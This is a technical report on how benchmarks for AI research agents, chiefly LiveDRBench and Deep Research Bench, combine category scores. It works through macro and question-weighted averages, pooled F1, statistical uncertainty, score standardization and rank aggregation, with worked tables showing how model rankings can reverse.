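The macro-average is the mean of the category scores, with each category counting equally. The question-weighted average counts each category in proportion to its number of questions. If there are $k$ categories, and category $c$ has $n_c$ questions and an F1 score of $F_c$, the macro-average $M$ and the question-weighted average $Q$ are:

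$$M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c F_c \qquad Q = \frac{\sum_c n_c F_c}{\sum_c n_c}$$

The pooled average, or micro-average, adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all questions and calculates one F1 from the totals, without using category scores. The paper reports $M$ as "Average" and $Q$ as "Weighted Average", and has no pooled score.

The table shows the calculation for OpenAI's agent. The last column is the share of the macro-average that depends on a single question in that category.

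| Category | Questions | F1 | Questions × F1 | Share per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFacts Geo | 19 | 0.721 | 13.70 | 0.7% |
| SciFacts Materials | 17 | 0.314 | 5.34 | 0.7% |
| NovelDS Identification | 6 | 0.667 | 4.00 | 2.1% |
| NovelDS Identification and Extraction | 11 | 0.470 | 5.17 | 1.1% |
| NovelDS Peer Retrieval | 3 | 0.585 | 1.76 | 4.2% |
| PriorArt | 17 | 0.539 | 9.16 | 0.7% |
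| Entities | 20 | 0.603 | 12.06 | 0.6% |
| Flights | 7 | 0.540 | 3.78 | 1.8% |
| Total | 100 | 4.439 | 54.97 | |

The macro-average is 4.439/8 = 0.555, and the question-weighted average is 54.97/100 = 0.550. Each category contributes an eighth of the macro-average, so a Peer Retrieval question counts almost seven times as much as an Entities question. In the question-weighted average, every question counts for 1%.

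Neither weighting necessarily matches what a particular user wants. The benchmark has 20 questions about lists of things such as films and books, and 7 about flight incidents, but people don't necessarily ask for lists about three times as often. For someone who mostly searches for prior art, the PriorArt score is more useful than either overall score.

### Two pairs of models that change places

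The paper's tables give both averages only for the three deep research agents. The next table shows averages calculated for this report from the paper's category scores for two ordinary language models with web search, OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Java and colleagues limited both models to about 30 seconds of thinking.

| Category | Questions | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
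| NovelDS Peer Retrieval | 3 | 0.345 | 0.196 | +0.149 |
| Flights | 7 | 0.304 | 0.215 | +0.089 |
| NovelDS Identification and Extraction | 11 | 0.168 | 0.142 | +0.026 |
| NovelDS Identification | 6 | 0.467 | 0.444 | +0.023 |
| SciFacts Materials | 17 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Entities | 20 | 0.115 | 0.151 | −0.036 |
| PriorArt | 17 | 0.254 | 0.307 | −0.053 |
| SciFacts Geo | 19 | 0.114 | 0.201 | −0.087 |
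| Macro-average | | 0.221 | 0.207 | +0.014 |
| Question-weighted average | | 0.166 | 0.184 | −0.018 |

o4-mini wins on the macro-average and loses on the question-weighted average. It leads in four categories with 27 questions between them, and Gemini leads in three with 56. Both score zero on the 17 materials questions.

The two methods agree on which agent has higher precision and which has higher recall. o4-mini has higher precision by both the macro-average (0.324 to 0.254) and the question-weighted average (0.263 to 0.228). Gemini has higher recall by both (0.196 to 0.189 and 0.177 to 0.138). Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong claims would therefore prefer o4-mini whichever average they used.

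The same calculation reverses the order of two of Perplexity's models. Sonar Pro leads Sonar Reasoning by 0.091 to 0.079 on the macro-average but trails it by 0.061 to 0.067 on the question-weighted average. OpenAI's agent ranks first under any category weights because it has the highest F1 of the nine systems in every category.

### The covariance rule

The gap between the two averages depends on whether a system does better in large categories or small ones. Let $\bar n$ be the mean number of questions per category, which is 12.5 in LiveDRBench. The covariance of category size and score is:

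$$\mathrm{Cov}(n,F) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c (n_c-\bar n)(F_c-M) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c n_c F_c - \bar n M$$

The total number of questions is $k\bar n$, so the sum of $n_c F_c$ equals $k\bar n Q$. Substituting this gives $\mathrm{Cov}(n,F) = \bar n Q - \bar n M$, and therefore:

$$Q = M + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n,F)}{\bar n}$$

For o4-mini the covariance is −0.686, which lowers its score from 0.221 to 0.166. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is −0.290, which lowers its score from 0.207 to 0.184. Both models do worse in the larger categories, but the effect is more than twice as strong for o4-mini.

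The rule also applies to the difference between two systems. o4-mini leads by 0.014 on the macro-average. Adding the change of −0.396/12.5, or −0.032, turns that lead into a deficit of 0.018. In general, the ranking of two systems reverses when the change has the opposite sign to the macro-average difference and is larger in absolute value.

Economists use the same identity to study industries. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) starts from Olley and Pakes's earlier result that an industry's productivity, weighted by market share, equals the plain mean of its firms' productivity plus a covariance between market share and productivity. This covariance is a sum over firms rather than an average, because market shares already include the division by the number of firms. Replacing each category's size with its share of the 100 questions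 would put LiveDRBench's scores in the same form.

Large disagreements seem to be uncommon, though few benchmarks publish both averages. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Weighting the categories equally and weighting the tasks equally gave rankings with a correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical rankings. Models whose scores varied greatly between categories shifted the most, by up to 0.044. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the sensory qualities of foods. Its macro-average and pooled rankings of 12 models had a correlation of 0.881, and the same model came first in both.

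The corresponding correlation for LiveDRBench's nine systems is 0.967, even though two of the 36 pairs of systems change places. A high correlation between the rankings therefore doesn't show that neighbouring systems keep the same order in both.

### Where one category ends and another begins

The macro-average also depends on how a benchmark's designers divide their questions into categories. Java and colleagues describe their tasks under five headings but count SciFacts as two categories and NovelDS as three. NovelDS therefore makes up 37.5% of the macro-average and Entities 12.5%, although each has 20 questions. The next table shows the effect of treating the five headings as the categories.

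| Method | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categories count equally | 0.221 | 0.207 |
| Five headings count equally, and so do the categories under each heading | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| Five headings count equally, and so do the questions under each heading | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| All 100 questions count equally | 0.166 | 0.184 |

The two models are practically tied in the third row, though no answer or grade has changed. Regrouping the questions can't affect the question-weighted average, which gives every question the same weight.

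The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a method like the one in the second row, averaging the evaluations in each category and then averaging the categories. The Beam team compared versions of their model by this score and used it as a target for improvement. Such a score is easiest to raise in small categories, where fewer questions need to improve. In LiveDRBench, improving F1 by 0.1 on the three Peer Retrieval questions would raise the macro-average by 0.0125, as much as the same improvement on all 20 Entities questions.

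### Pooling favours long lists

When a benchmark pools the counts, it weights each question by the denominator of its F1, which is the number of claims in the answer plus the number in the gold set. Questions with long gold lists or long answers therefore count for more.

Suppose a benchmark has two questions, the first with one gold item and the second with 30. Agent A gets the first question right and lists 20 items for the second, 15 of them correct. Agent B gives one wrong item for the first question and lists 25 items for the second, 20 of them correct.

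| Agent | F1, short question | F1, long question | Mean F1 | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.615 |
| B | 0.000 | 0.727 | 0.364 | 0.702 |

Agent B has less than half of A's mean F1 but wins on the pooled score, because the short question hardly counts.

In LiveDRBench, pooling would favour systems that do well on Entities, where the gold lists have 8 to 30 items, whereas the answer to an Identification question is one dataset. The paper doesn't give the number of claims in each category, but if the 20 Entities questions averaged 15 gold items and the other 80 questions averaged 2, Entities would contain 300 of the 460 gold claims. Entities would then have 65% of the weight in pooled recall, compared with 20% in question-weighted recall and 12.5% in the macro-average.

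An agent's own answers also affect the weights in pooled precision and F1. An agent that writes a long, mostly wrong list for one question increases that question's weight in its score. Two agents with the same F1 on every question can therefore have different pooled scores.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an ordinary classification example in which a program puts 100 items into three classes and gets 80 right. Pooled precision, recall and F1 are all 80.0%, since each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Macro-averaged recall is only 74.4%, because the program finds just half of the items in one class, a weakness the pooled figure doesn't show. For research agents, pooled precision and recall can differ, because an agent can leave out a correct claim without adding a wrong one.

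### The mean of F1 scores and the F1 of mean scores

The LiveDRBench paper gives OpenAI's agent an F1 of 0.555 and, in the same row, an average precision of 0.633 and an average recall of 0.523. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.573, which differs from the published F1 because the published figure is an average of separate F1 scores, as in FIRE-Bench.

In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found researchers using both calculations under the name "macro F1". They call the first "averaged F1" and the second "F1 of averages", and they prove that the second is never lower. For example, if a system has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 in one category and the reverse in another, its F1 is 0.18 in each, so its averaged F1 is also 0.18. But its precision and recall both average 0.5, so its F1 of averages is 0.5.

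If $P_c$ and $R_c$ are the precision and recall in category $c$, the gap is:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k\sum_c (P_c+R_c)}\sum_{c,d}\frac{(P_cR_d-P_dR_c)^2}{(P_c+R_c)(P_d+R_d)}$$

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of categories $c$ and $d$. In the example, the formula gives 1.28/4 = 0.32, the difference between 0.5 and 0.18. The gap is zero when the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every category. It approaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the categories have almost perfect precision and no recall and the other half have the opposite.

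For OpenAI's agent, the gap arises partly within categories and partly between them. Calculating F1 from each category's average precision and recall, then averaging the eight results, gives 0.566, which is about 0.011 above the published 0.555 and 0.007 below the 0.573 calculated from overall average precision and recall.

The paper also seems to mix the two methods. Gemini's agent has a PriorArt F1 of 0.082, below both its precision (0.106) and its recall (0.096). A harmonic mean lies between the two numbers, so this F1 must be an average over questions. In the two SciFacts categories, however, all six F1 scores of the deep research agents match the harmonic mean of their average precision and recall. The Geo scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't match it; for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published score is 0.201 and the harmonic mean would be 0.231. The mix may slightly raise the deep research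 agents' scores relative to those of the ordinary models, but it doesn't affect the comparison between o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The choice of formula alone can reverse a ranking. In an example from Opitz and Burst, making a classifier favour one class raises its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers its averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaged F1, because F1 of averages can reward a system for making opposite kinds of error in different classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) acknowledges that F1 of averages is arguably truer to the name "macro F1", but argues that it is harder to interpret because it multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every class. The covariance rule doesn't hold for F1 of averages for the same reason.

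The ranking of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro still depends on the weighting when F1 is computed from average precision and average recall. o4-mini leads by 0.239 to 0.221 when categories count equally, and Gemini leads by 0.199 to 0.181 when questions count equally.

### Three questions behind the reversal

The two averages rank these models differently on the benchmark's 100 questions, but they might not on a new set of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Under that assumption, the standard error of an average score, which is its typical distance from the average over the larger set, is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the standard error would be 0.17 for the 3 Peer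 Retrieval questions and 0.07 for the 20 Entities questions.

The macro-average gives the noisiest categories as much weight as the others. If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation within category $c$, the standard errors of the two averages are:

$$SE(M) = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}} \qquad SE(Q) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}}{\sum_c n_c}$$

If question scores have the same standard deviation σ in every category, the standard error is 0.122σ for the macro-average and 0.100σ for the question-weighted average. The macro-average of LiveDRBench's 100 questions is therefore about as precise as a plain average of 67 questions, and Peer Retrieval contributes 35% of the macro-average's variance.

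The reversal also depends on Peer Retrieval. o4-mini's lead of 0.149 in that category adds 0.019 to its macro-average lead, which is only 0.014 in total. Without the category, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the higher macro-average, 0.209 to 0.203, so both averages put it first, and they no longer disagree about the two Sonar models. If o4-mini's F1 on one of the category's three questions had been a third of a point lower, its macro-average would have been no higher than Gemini's.

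### Whether the leads could be noise

Miller recommends comparing two models by the difference between their scores on each question. Some questions are hard for both models, and taking differences removes that shared variation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' question scores, the standard error of a difference in plain averages is:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

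With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The paper's tables contain only category averages, so they don't show how much the differences vary between questions.

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored zero on every materials question, so that category adds no observed variation. If the per-question differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of the other seven categories, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.014 ± 0.07 for the macro-average and −0.018 ± 0.05 for the question-weighted average. Both include zero. The macro-average interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below about 0.06, and the question-weighted interval only if it were below about 0.10.

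Values that low are unlikely when many questions have only one or a few right answers. If a model averaged 0.201 and each of its scores was either 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be 0.40. The reversal could therefore easily be noise, and these results don't show which of the two models is better by either average.

With the question scores, anyone could check this using a paired bootstrap:

1. Within each category, draw as many questions as it contains, at random and with replacement, keeping both models' scores for each question together.
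2. Recalculate the category scores, both averages and the difference between the models.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Beam Model Technical Report* uses 10,000 repetitions and likewise reruns its whole averaging procedure in each one. Drawing within categories matters for a benchmark like LiveDRBench. If the 100 questions were drawn from the whole set instead, about 5% of samples would contain no Peer Retrieval question, and the eight-category macro-average would be undefined for those samples.

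The bootstrap works poorly with only three questions. On average, one in nine resamples consists of the same question three times, and the method underestimates the standard error of the three questions' average by about 18%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Intervals from the bootstrap and from the normal approximation were too narrow, especially for the smallest benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They add that a large benchmark made up of different sub-tasks has the same problem, because each sub-task should be treated separately.

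The normal approximation also fails on the materials questions, where it gives a model with no correct answers out of 17 a score of exactly 0, with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to about 18% if each question is simply right or wrong. The tie at zero therefore doesn't show that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are equally bad at finding materials.

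Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method for F1, but it applies to F1 calculated from pooled counts and treats each count as independent. Claims in one answer usually aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands a question may get all of them wrong. For a pooled score, it is safer to resample whole questions with all their claims. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples paraphrases of the same question together for the same reason. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The software library *evalci* (2026) performs paired and clustered comparisons.

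Running the models several times would help only in part. Miller separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and repeated runs reduce only the latter. In an example with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. More runs would therefore not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only three Peer Retrieval questions.

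Another option is to give small categories less influence. *TasteBench* also reports a partially pooled score, which moves each category's score towards a common mean, and further when the category has few items. Its category scores moved about 91% of the way, so the result was close to the pooled average. Partial pooling makes the overall score more stable, but it gives up equal treatment of categories, which is the reason for using a macro-average.

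None of these intervals accounts for systematic grading errors, a limitation *Beam Model Technical Report* notes for its own intervals. Replacing GPT-4o's grades with human ones raised the PriorArt score of Gemini's agent by 0.051. A change of that size in one model's PriorArt score would move its macro-average by 0.006 and its question-weighted average by 0.009. Each shift is nearly half the lead on that average in the comparison between o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

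## Averaging different kinds of score in Deep Research Bench

LiveDRBench scores all eight of its categories with F1, so its overall score is at least an average of numbers of the same kind. Deep Research Bench averages right-or-wrong grades, recall, F1 and the accuracy of probability estimates. FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI-based research, published it in May 2025 and drew about 40% of the tasks from its work for clients. (The similarly named *DeepResearch Bench* is a different benchmark, with 100 tasks from 22 academic and professional fields.)

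### The categories and their scores

The original version had 89 tasks in eight categories, which Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, score as follows:

| Category | Tasks | What the agent must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Number | 18 | Find a reliable figure and its source | Right or wrong |
| Find Dataset | 12 | Find links to relevant datasets | Recall |
| Validate Claim | 12 | Estimate the probability that a claim is true | Closeness to analysts' estimate |
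| Find Original Source | 11 | Trace a claim back to where it first appeared | Right or wrong |
| Derive Number | 10 | Calculate a figure from several sources | Right or wrong |
| Populate Reference Class | 10 | List everything that fits a description | F1 or recall |
| Gather Evidence | 9 | Find the key evidence on a question | Recall |
| Compile Dataset | 7 | Build a table with given columns | F1 or recall |

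An answer to a Find Number task is right only if the figure is correct, an excerpt from the source supports it, and the source is at least as reliable as the one in the gold answer. A correct figure from a less reliable source therefore scores zero, much as a correct material paired with the wrong paper does in LiveDRBench.

Recall on its own would reward long lists, so Bosse and colleagues usually limit how many items an agent may return. In one example, an agent may list 15 of a company's projects and gets full marks if the list includes the three most prominent ones.

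In Validate Claim, analysts give a probability $h$ that a claim is true, and the agent gives its own estimate $a$. The score is:

$$s = 1 - \frac{|a-h|}{\max(h,\,1-h)}$$

If the analysts' answer is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.667. Bosse and colleagues admit that an agent with better judgement than the analysts could lose credit for it.

FutureSearch averages the scores within each category, then averages "across all tasks" to get the overall score. The paper uses "task" to mean a category, which suggests that all eight categories count equally, but on the leaderboard the word also means a single question. The calculations below assume equal weights for the categories.

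### Results in 2025 and 2026

Bosse and colleagues ran each model as a simple agent that could search and read web pages. They tested these agents on the live web and on RetroSearch, a stored collection of pages that keeps results comparable as the web changes. The table compares some of their results with FutureSearch's leaderboard of 10 June 2026, which uses stored pages and has grown to 169 tasks. "High" and "low" are settings for how much the model reasons.

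| Model | Live web, 2025 | Stored pages, 2025 | Stored pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | | | 0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) | | | 0.549 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | | | 0.548 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | | | 0.540 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | | | 0.502 |
| GPT-5 (low) | | | 0.496 |
| GPT-5 (high) | | | 0.481 |
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.452 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.49 | 0.44 | |
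| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.415 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | |

The 2025 and 2026 columns aren't directly comparable. In *A guide for LLM assisted web research* (2025), FutureSearch says it changed some tasks and the agent software within weeks of the paper. On stored pages, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied in the paper but are 0.037 apart on the newer leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which FutureSearch has tested on its forecasting benchmark.

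Small gaps on the leaderboard probably mean little. The top three configurations are within 0.005 of each other, and GPT-5 scores slightly lower with high reasoning than with low.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8 on the 2025 version, because some gold answers are subjective or mistaken and the judge models make errors. They tested 11 commercial research products once each, on the 66 tasks that didn't require blocking a web page. ChatGPT with o3 and web search came first, ahead of OpenAI's slower Deep Research.

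### What the mean measures

A score of 0.5 means something different in each category. In Find Number, it means the agent got half the questions entirely right. In Gather Evidence, the agent may have found half the key items for every question. In Validate Claim, the agent may have done no research, because answering "50%" to every claim scores 0.5/max(h, 1 − h), which is never below 0.5.

Bosse and colleagues warn against comparing scores between categories. An agent that scores higher on Find Number than on Derive Number isn't necessarily better at finding figures than at deriving them. Ranking agents by their average score doesn't require comparable levels, since adding 0.2 to every agent's score in one category would leave the ranking unchanged, but it does require comparable differences, because a gain of 0.1 counts the same in every category. A gain of 0.1 means about two more correct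 figures out of 18 in Find Number, and estimates 5 to 10 percentage points closer to the analysts' in Validate Claim. There is no obvious reason to value these equally.

Validate Claim also seems to measure something other than web research. Agents averaged 0.62 with the live web, and models with no tools averaged 0.61. Bosse and colleagues don't know whether the models remembered the topics or were good at judging what is plausible. If all categories have equal weight, this one contributes about 0.08 of the average agent's overall live-web score of 0.39, or about a fifth.

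### How one category can decide the ranking

Suppose two invented systems, A and B, take a test with four of these categories. The last column gives the standard deviation of each category's scores across all the systems tested.

| Category | A | B | A's lead | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate Claim | 0.68 | 0.62 | +0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gather Evidence | 0.22 | 0.18 | +0.04 | 0.02 |
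| Find Dataset | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| Find Number | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.463 | 0.478 | −0.015 | |

A scores higher than B in three of the four categories, by margins that are large compared with the usual differences between systems in those categories. B still has the higher average because scores differ most in Find Number.

The influence of a category can be expressed as its share of the variance in the mean scores $M$ across systems. With $k$ categories, and scores $F_c$ in category $c$, the share is:

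$$\text{share}_c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F_c,M)}{k\,\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

If the category scores are uncorrelated, each category's share is its variance divided by the sum of the variances, which is 0.0400/0.0429 = 93% for Find Number. If they are perfectly correlated, standard deviations replace the variances and Find Number's share is 0.20/0.29 = 69%. Strong models tend to be better at most things, so a realistic figure would lie between the two. Both shares are far above the category's nominal weight of 25%.

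A wide spread isn't a fault if systems really differ more at finding numbers, since a category in which they are all equally good doesn't help anyone choose between them. But the scoring rule also affects the spread. If the analysts were certain about every claim, rescaling Validate Claim so that a constant answer of "50%" scored 0 instead of 0.5 would double all the differences in that category and leave A and B tied.

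LiveDRBench has a milder form of this problem, because Java and colleagues require correct sub-claims in some categories and only a name in others. For example, the materials category adds 0.016 to Perplexity's macro-average lead over Gemini when answers must give the source paper as well as the material, rather than 0.002 when they need only the material.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how easily such changes alter rankings. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order, so arguably it shouldn't affect the overall ranking if the ranking method is good. They looked for the replacements that would change the overall ranking most.

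They also measured diversity, meaning how much the tasks disagree about which models are best. With $n$ tasks and $m$ models, where $r_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar r$ is the mean of these sums, diversity is:

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

$W$ is 0 when every task ranks the models identically, and 1 when the rank sums are all equal. $W$ would be 0.75 for A and B.

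Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, more diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. None had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task and a benchmark with random rankings. This makes sense, because the method of combining categories matters only when the categories disagree. Deep Research Bench wasn't in the study, but FutureSearch designed its categories to be diverse, so its overall ranking is probably also sensitive to how they are combined.

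### Standardizing the scores

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Score Standardization for Inter-Collection Comparison of Retrieval Systems*, proposed a way to compare search systems tested on different collections. For each search topic, they subtract the mean score μ of a reference set of systems and divide by its standard deviation σ:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

They then use the normal distribution to turn $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. The same method could standardize scores within a benchmark's categories. In the example, A's leads become 2, 2, 1 and −1 standard deviations, so A wins by 1 on average.

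The best argument for standardizing is that no category gets extra influence just because its scores are spread out. Standardizing also seems to make real differences easier to detect. *A New Perspective on Score Standardization* (Urbano, De Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) found that statistical tests comparing systems across different sets of TREC topics had about twice as much power with standardized scores as with raw scores. *Score Aggregation Techniques in Retrieval Experimentation* found that standardizing gave more consistent rankings when many scores were close to zero. A geometric mean helped too, but less consistently.

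The main defect is that a system's score depends on the reference set. If the four standard deviations were equal in another reference set, B would win, though neither system had changed. Urbano and colleagues suggest using state-of-the-art systems as the reference, but for research agents this set changes every few months. Standardizing can also magnify noise. If systems differ in Validate Claim only by chance, dividing by a tiny standard deviation gives those chance differences as much influence as the real differences in Find Number.

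### Combining ranks

Another option is to rank the systems in each category and combine the rankings. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends a Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking that disagrees with the category rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. A beats B in three of the four categories, so A comes first. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that finding this consensus is computationally hard in general, but adding up each system's ranks usually comes close.

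This method doesn't need comparable units, because stretching or shifting a category's scores can't change the order within it. In the experiments in *What are the best systems?*, it was more reliable and robust than the mean, and it picked different systems as the best. Its main defect is that it ignores the size of each lead, so a system that wins three categories by 0.001 and loses the fourth by 0.5 would still come first.

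Adding another system can also change the order of those already ranked. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks:

- on four tasks, the order is 1, 2, 3;
- on three tasks, it is 2, 3, 1;
- on two tasks, it is 3, 1, 2.

Counting how often each model beats another gives 10 wins each for models 1 and 2, and 7 for model 3. A fourth model is then added, ranking just behind model 2 on the first seven tasks and last on the other two. Model 2 beats it on all nine tasks, while model 1 beats it on only six. Model 2 therefore leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, even though the original three models keep the same order on every task. The paper mistakenly credits model 1 with 17 wins.

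A Kemeny consensus keeps model 1 ahead of model 2 in this example, but it can fail in others. Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to show that every method of combining ranks must violate at least one of these conditions when any set of rankings is possible:

- no single task dictates the result;
- if every task prefers one model to another, so does the overall ranking;
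- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Developers can also manipulate rankings deliberately. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares training on benchmark data to bribing voters. The developer chooses which tasks to train on so that its model comes first overall.

### Weights from users and experts

A benchmark can instead weight its categories by how often people ask for each kind of work. The average can then be read as the expected score on a typical request. If the other three categories in the example are equally common, B has the higher average whenever more than 19% of requests are for Find Number.

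Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *DRACO* in a similar way. They took 1,000 difficult requests that people had made to Perplexity's research agent in September and October 2025, had a language model rewrite and extend them, and picked 100 that matched the mix of subjects among the agent's users. But one company's users may want different things from everyone else, and their needs may change. Frequency also doesn't measure importance, since a rare medical question may matter more than a dozen shopping comparisons. Even if the frequencies were correct, a right-or-wrong score would still not be comparable with recall.

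DRACO also has experts write a rubric for each task, with an average of 39 criteria. A judge model decides whether a report meets each one. Criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is negative if it describes a fault, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights and limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$S = \max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_{\text{met}} w_i}{\sum_i \max(0,w_i)}\right)\right)$$

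The weights can reflect the consequences of an error. They range from +20 to −500, the penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation. Suppose a rubric has 39 positive criteria worth 300 points and one fault worth −500. A report that meets all 39 and also commits the fault scores 0, which seems right if the advice could kill someone.

But the weights are subjective, and a few large ones can decide the result, so Zhong and colleagues also report an unweighted pass rate, which would be 39/40 for that report. The overall pattern was similar by both measures. Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 70.5% on this Perplexity benchmark, Gemini's agent 59.0%, and OpenAI's o3 agent 52.1%. The expert weights apply only within a task. Each task's score has the same maximum and counts equally in the average, so the number of tasks in each subject still determines how much that subject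 counts.

A benchmark can also cancel all credit for a serious failure. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, average the share of automatic checks passed with experts' ratings on five criteria, but a response scores zero overall if it gets zero on any criterion. OpenAI's o3 agent averaged 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5, after the rule zeroed 10%, 30% and 41% of their responses respectively. The remaining responses averaged about 68 for o3, 75 for Gemini and 66 for Claude, so o3's lead over Gemini comes from fewer zeroed responses. o3 might have led without the rule too, because the experts' average rating across all responses was 1.89 out of 3 for o3 and 1.68 for Gemini. Asthana and colleagues report that changing the weights moved the averages by less than a point and preserved the order of the agents, but the order they give,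 with Claude first and o3 last, is the reverse of their main result.

FutureSearch uses explicit weights on its newest forecasting benchmark, which has 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 that ask for a number. It counts each numeric question three times because it considers them more informative, which raises their share of the weight from 16% to 36%. With these weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.137 and Muse Spark 1.3 scores 0.141 (lower is better). If every question counted once, both would score about 0.138.

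### Reporting no overall score

A benchmark can also publish the category scores without combining them. This requires no assumptions about how a gain in one category compares with a gain in another, and readers can look at the categories they care about. Someone who wants reliable figures would choose B, and someone who wants datasets or evidence would choose A.

One system still ranks above another under any positive weights, and any rescaling that keeps the order within categories, if it is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. In DRBench Pro, by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 has the highest scores for both breadth (53.1%) and depth (61.9%), so it ranks first without a combined score. The breadth and depth rankings differ below it, where Grok 4.5 is ahead of OpenAI's o3 Deep Research on breadth (49.1% to 45.8%) but slightly behind on depth (53.7% to 54.3%).

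The more categories a benchmark has, the less likely one system is to win all of them. If two systems were equally good and chance decided each of Deep Research Bench's eight categories, one of them would win all eight only once in 128 comparisons. Category scores are also noisier than the total because each covers fewer tasks. Compile Dataset, for example, had only seven in 2025. Even on MMLU, a much larger and widely used exam-style benchmark, Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings varied substantially between subjects. They argue that anyone naming a top model must take this variation into account.

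The biggest practical objection is that people who have to choose one system will combine the scores anyway, probably with equal weights and without looking at the scoring rules. A total with stated weights is better, provided the category scores appear beside it. For Deep Research Bench, weights based on users' requests would be easier to defend than equal ones. Recalculating the total without Validate Claim would show how much the ranking depends on that category, where web access barely helps.
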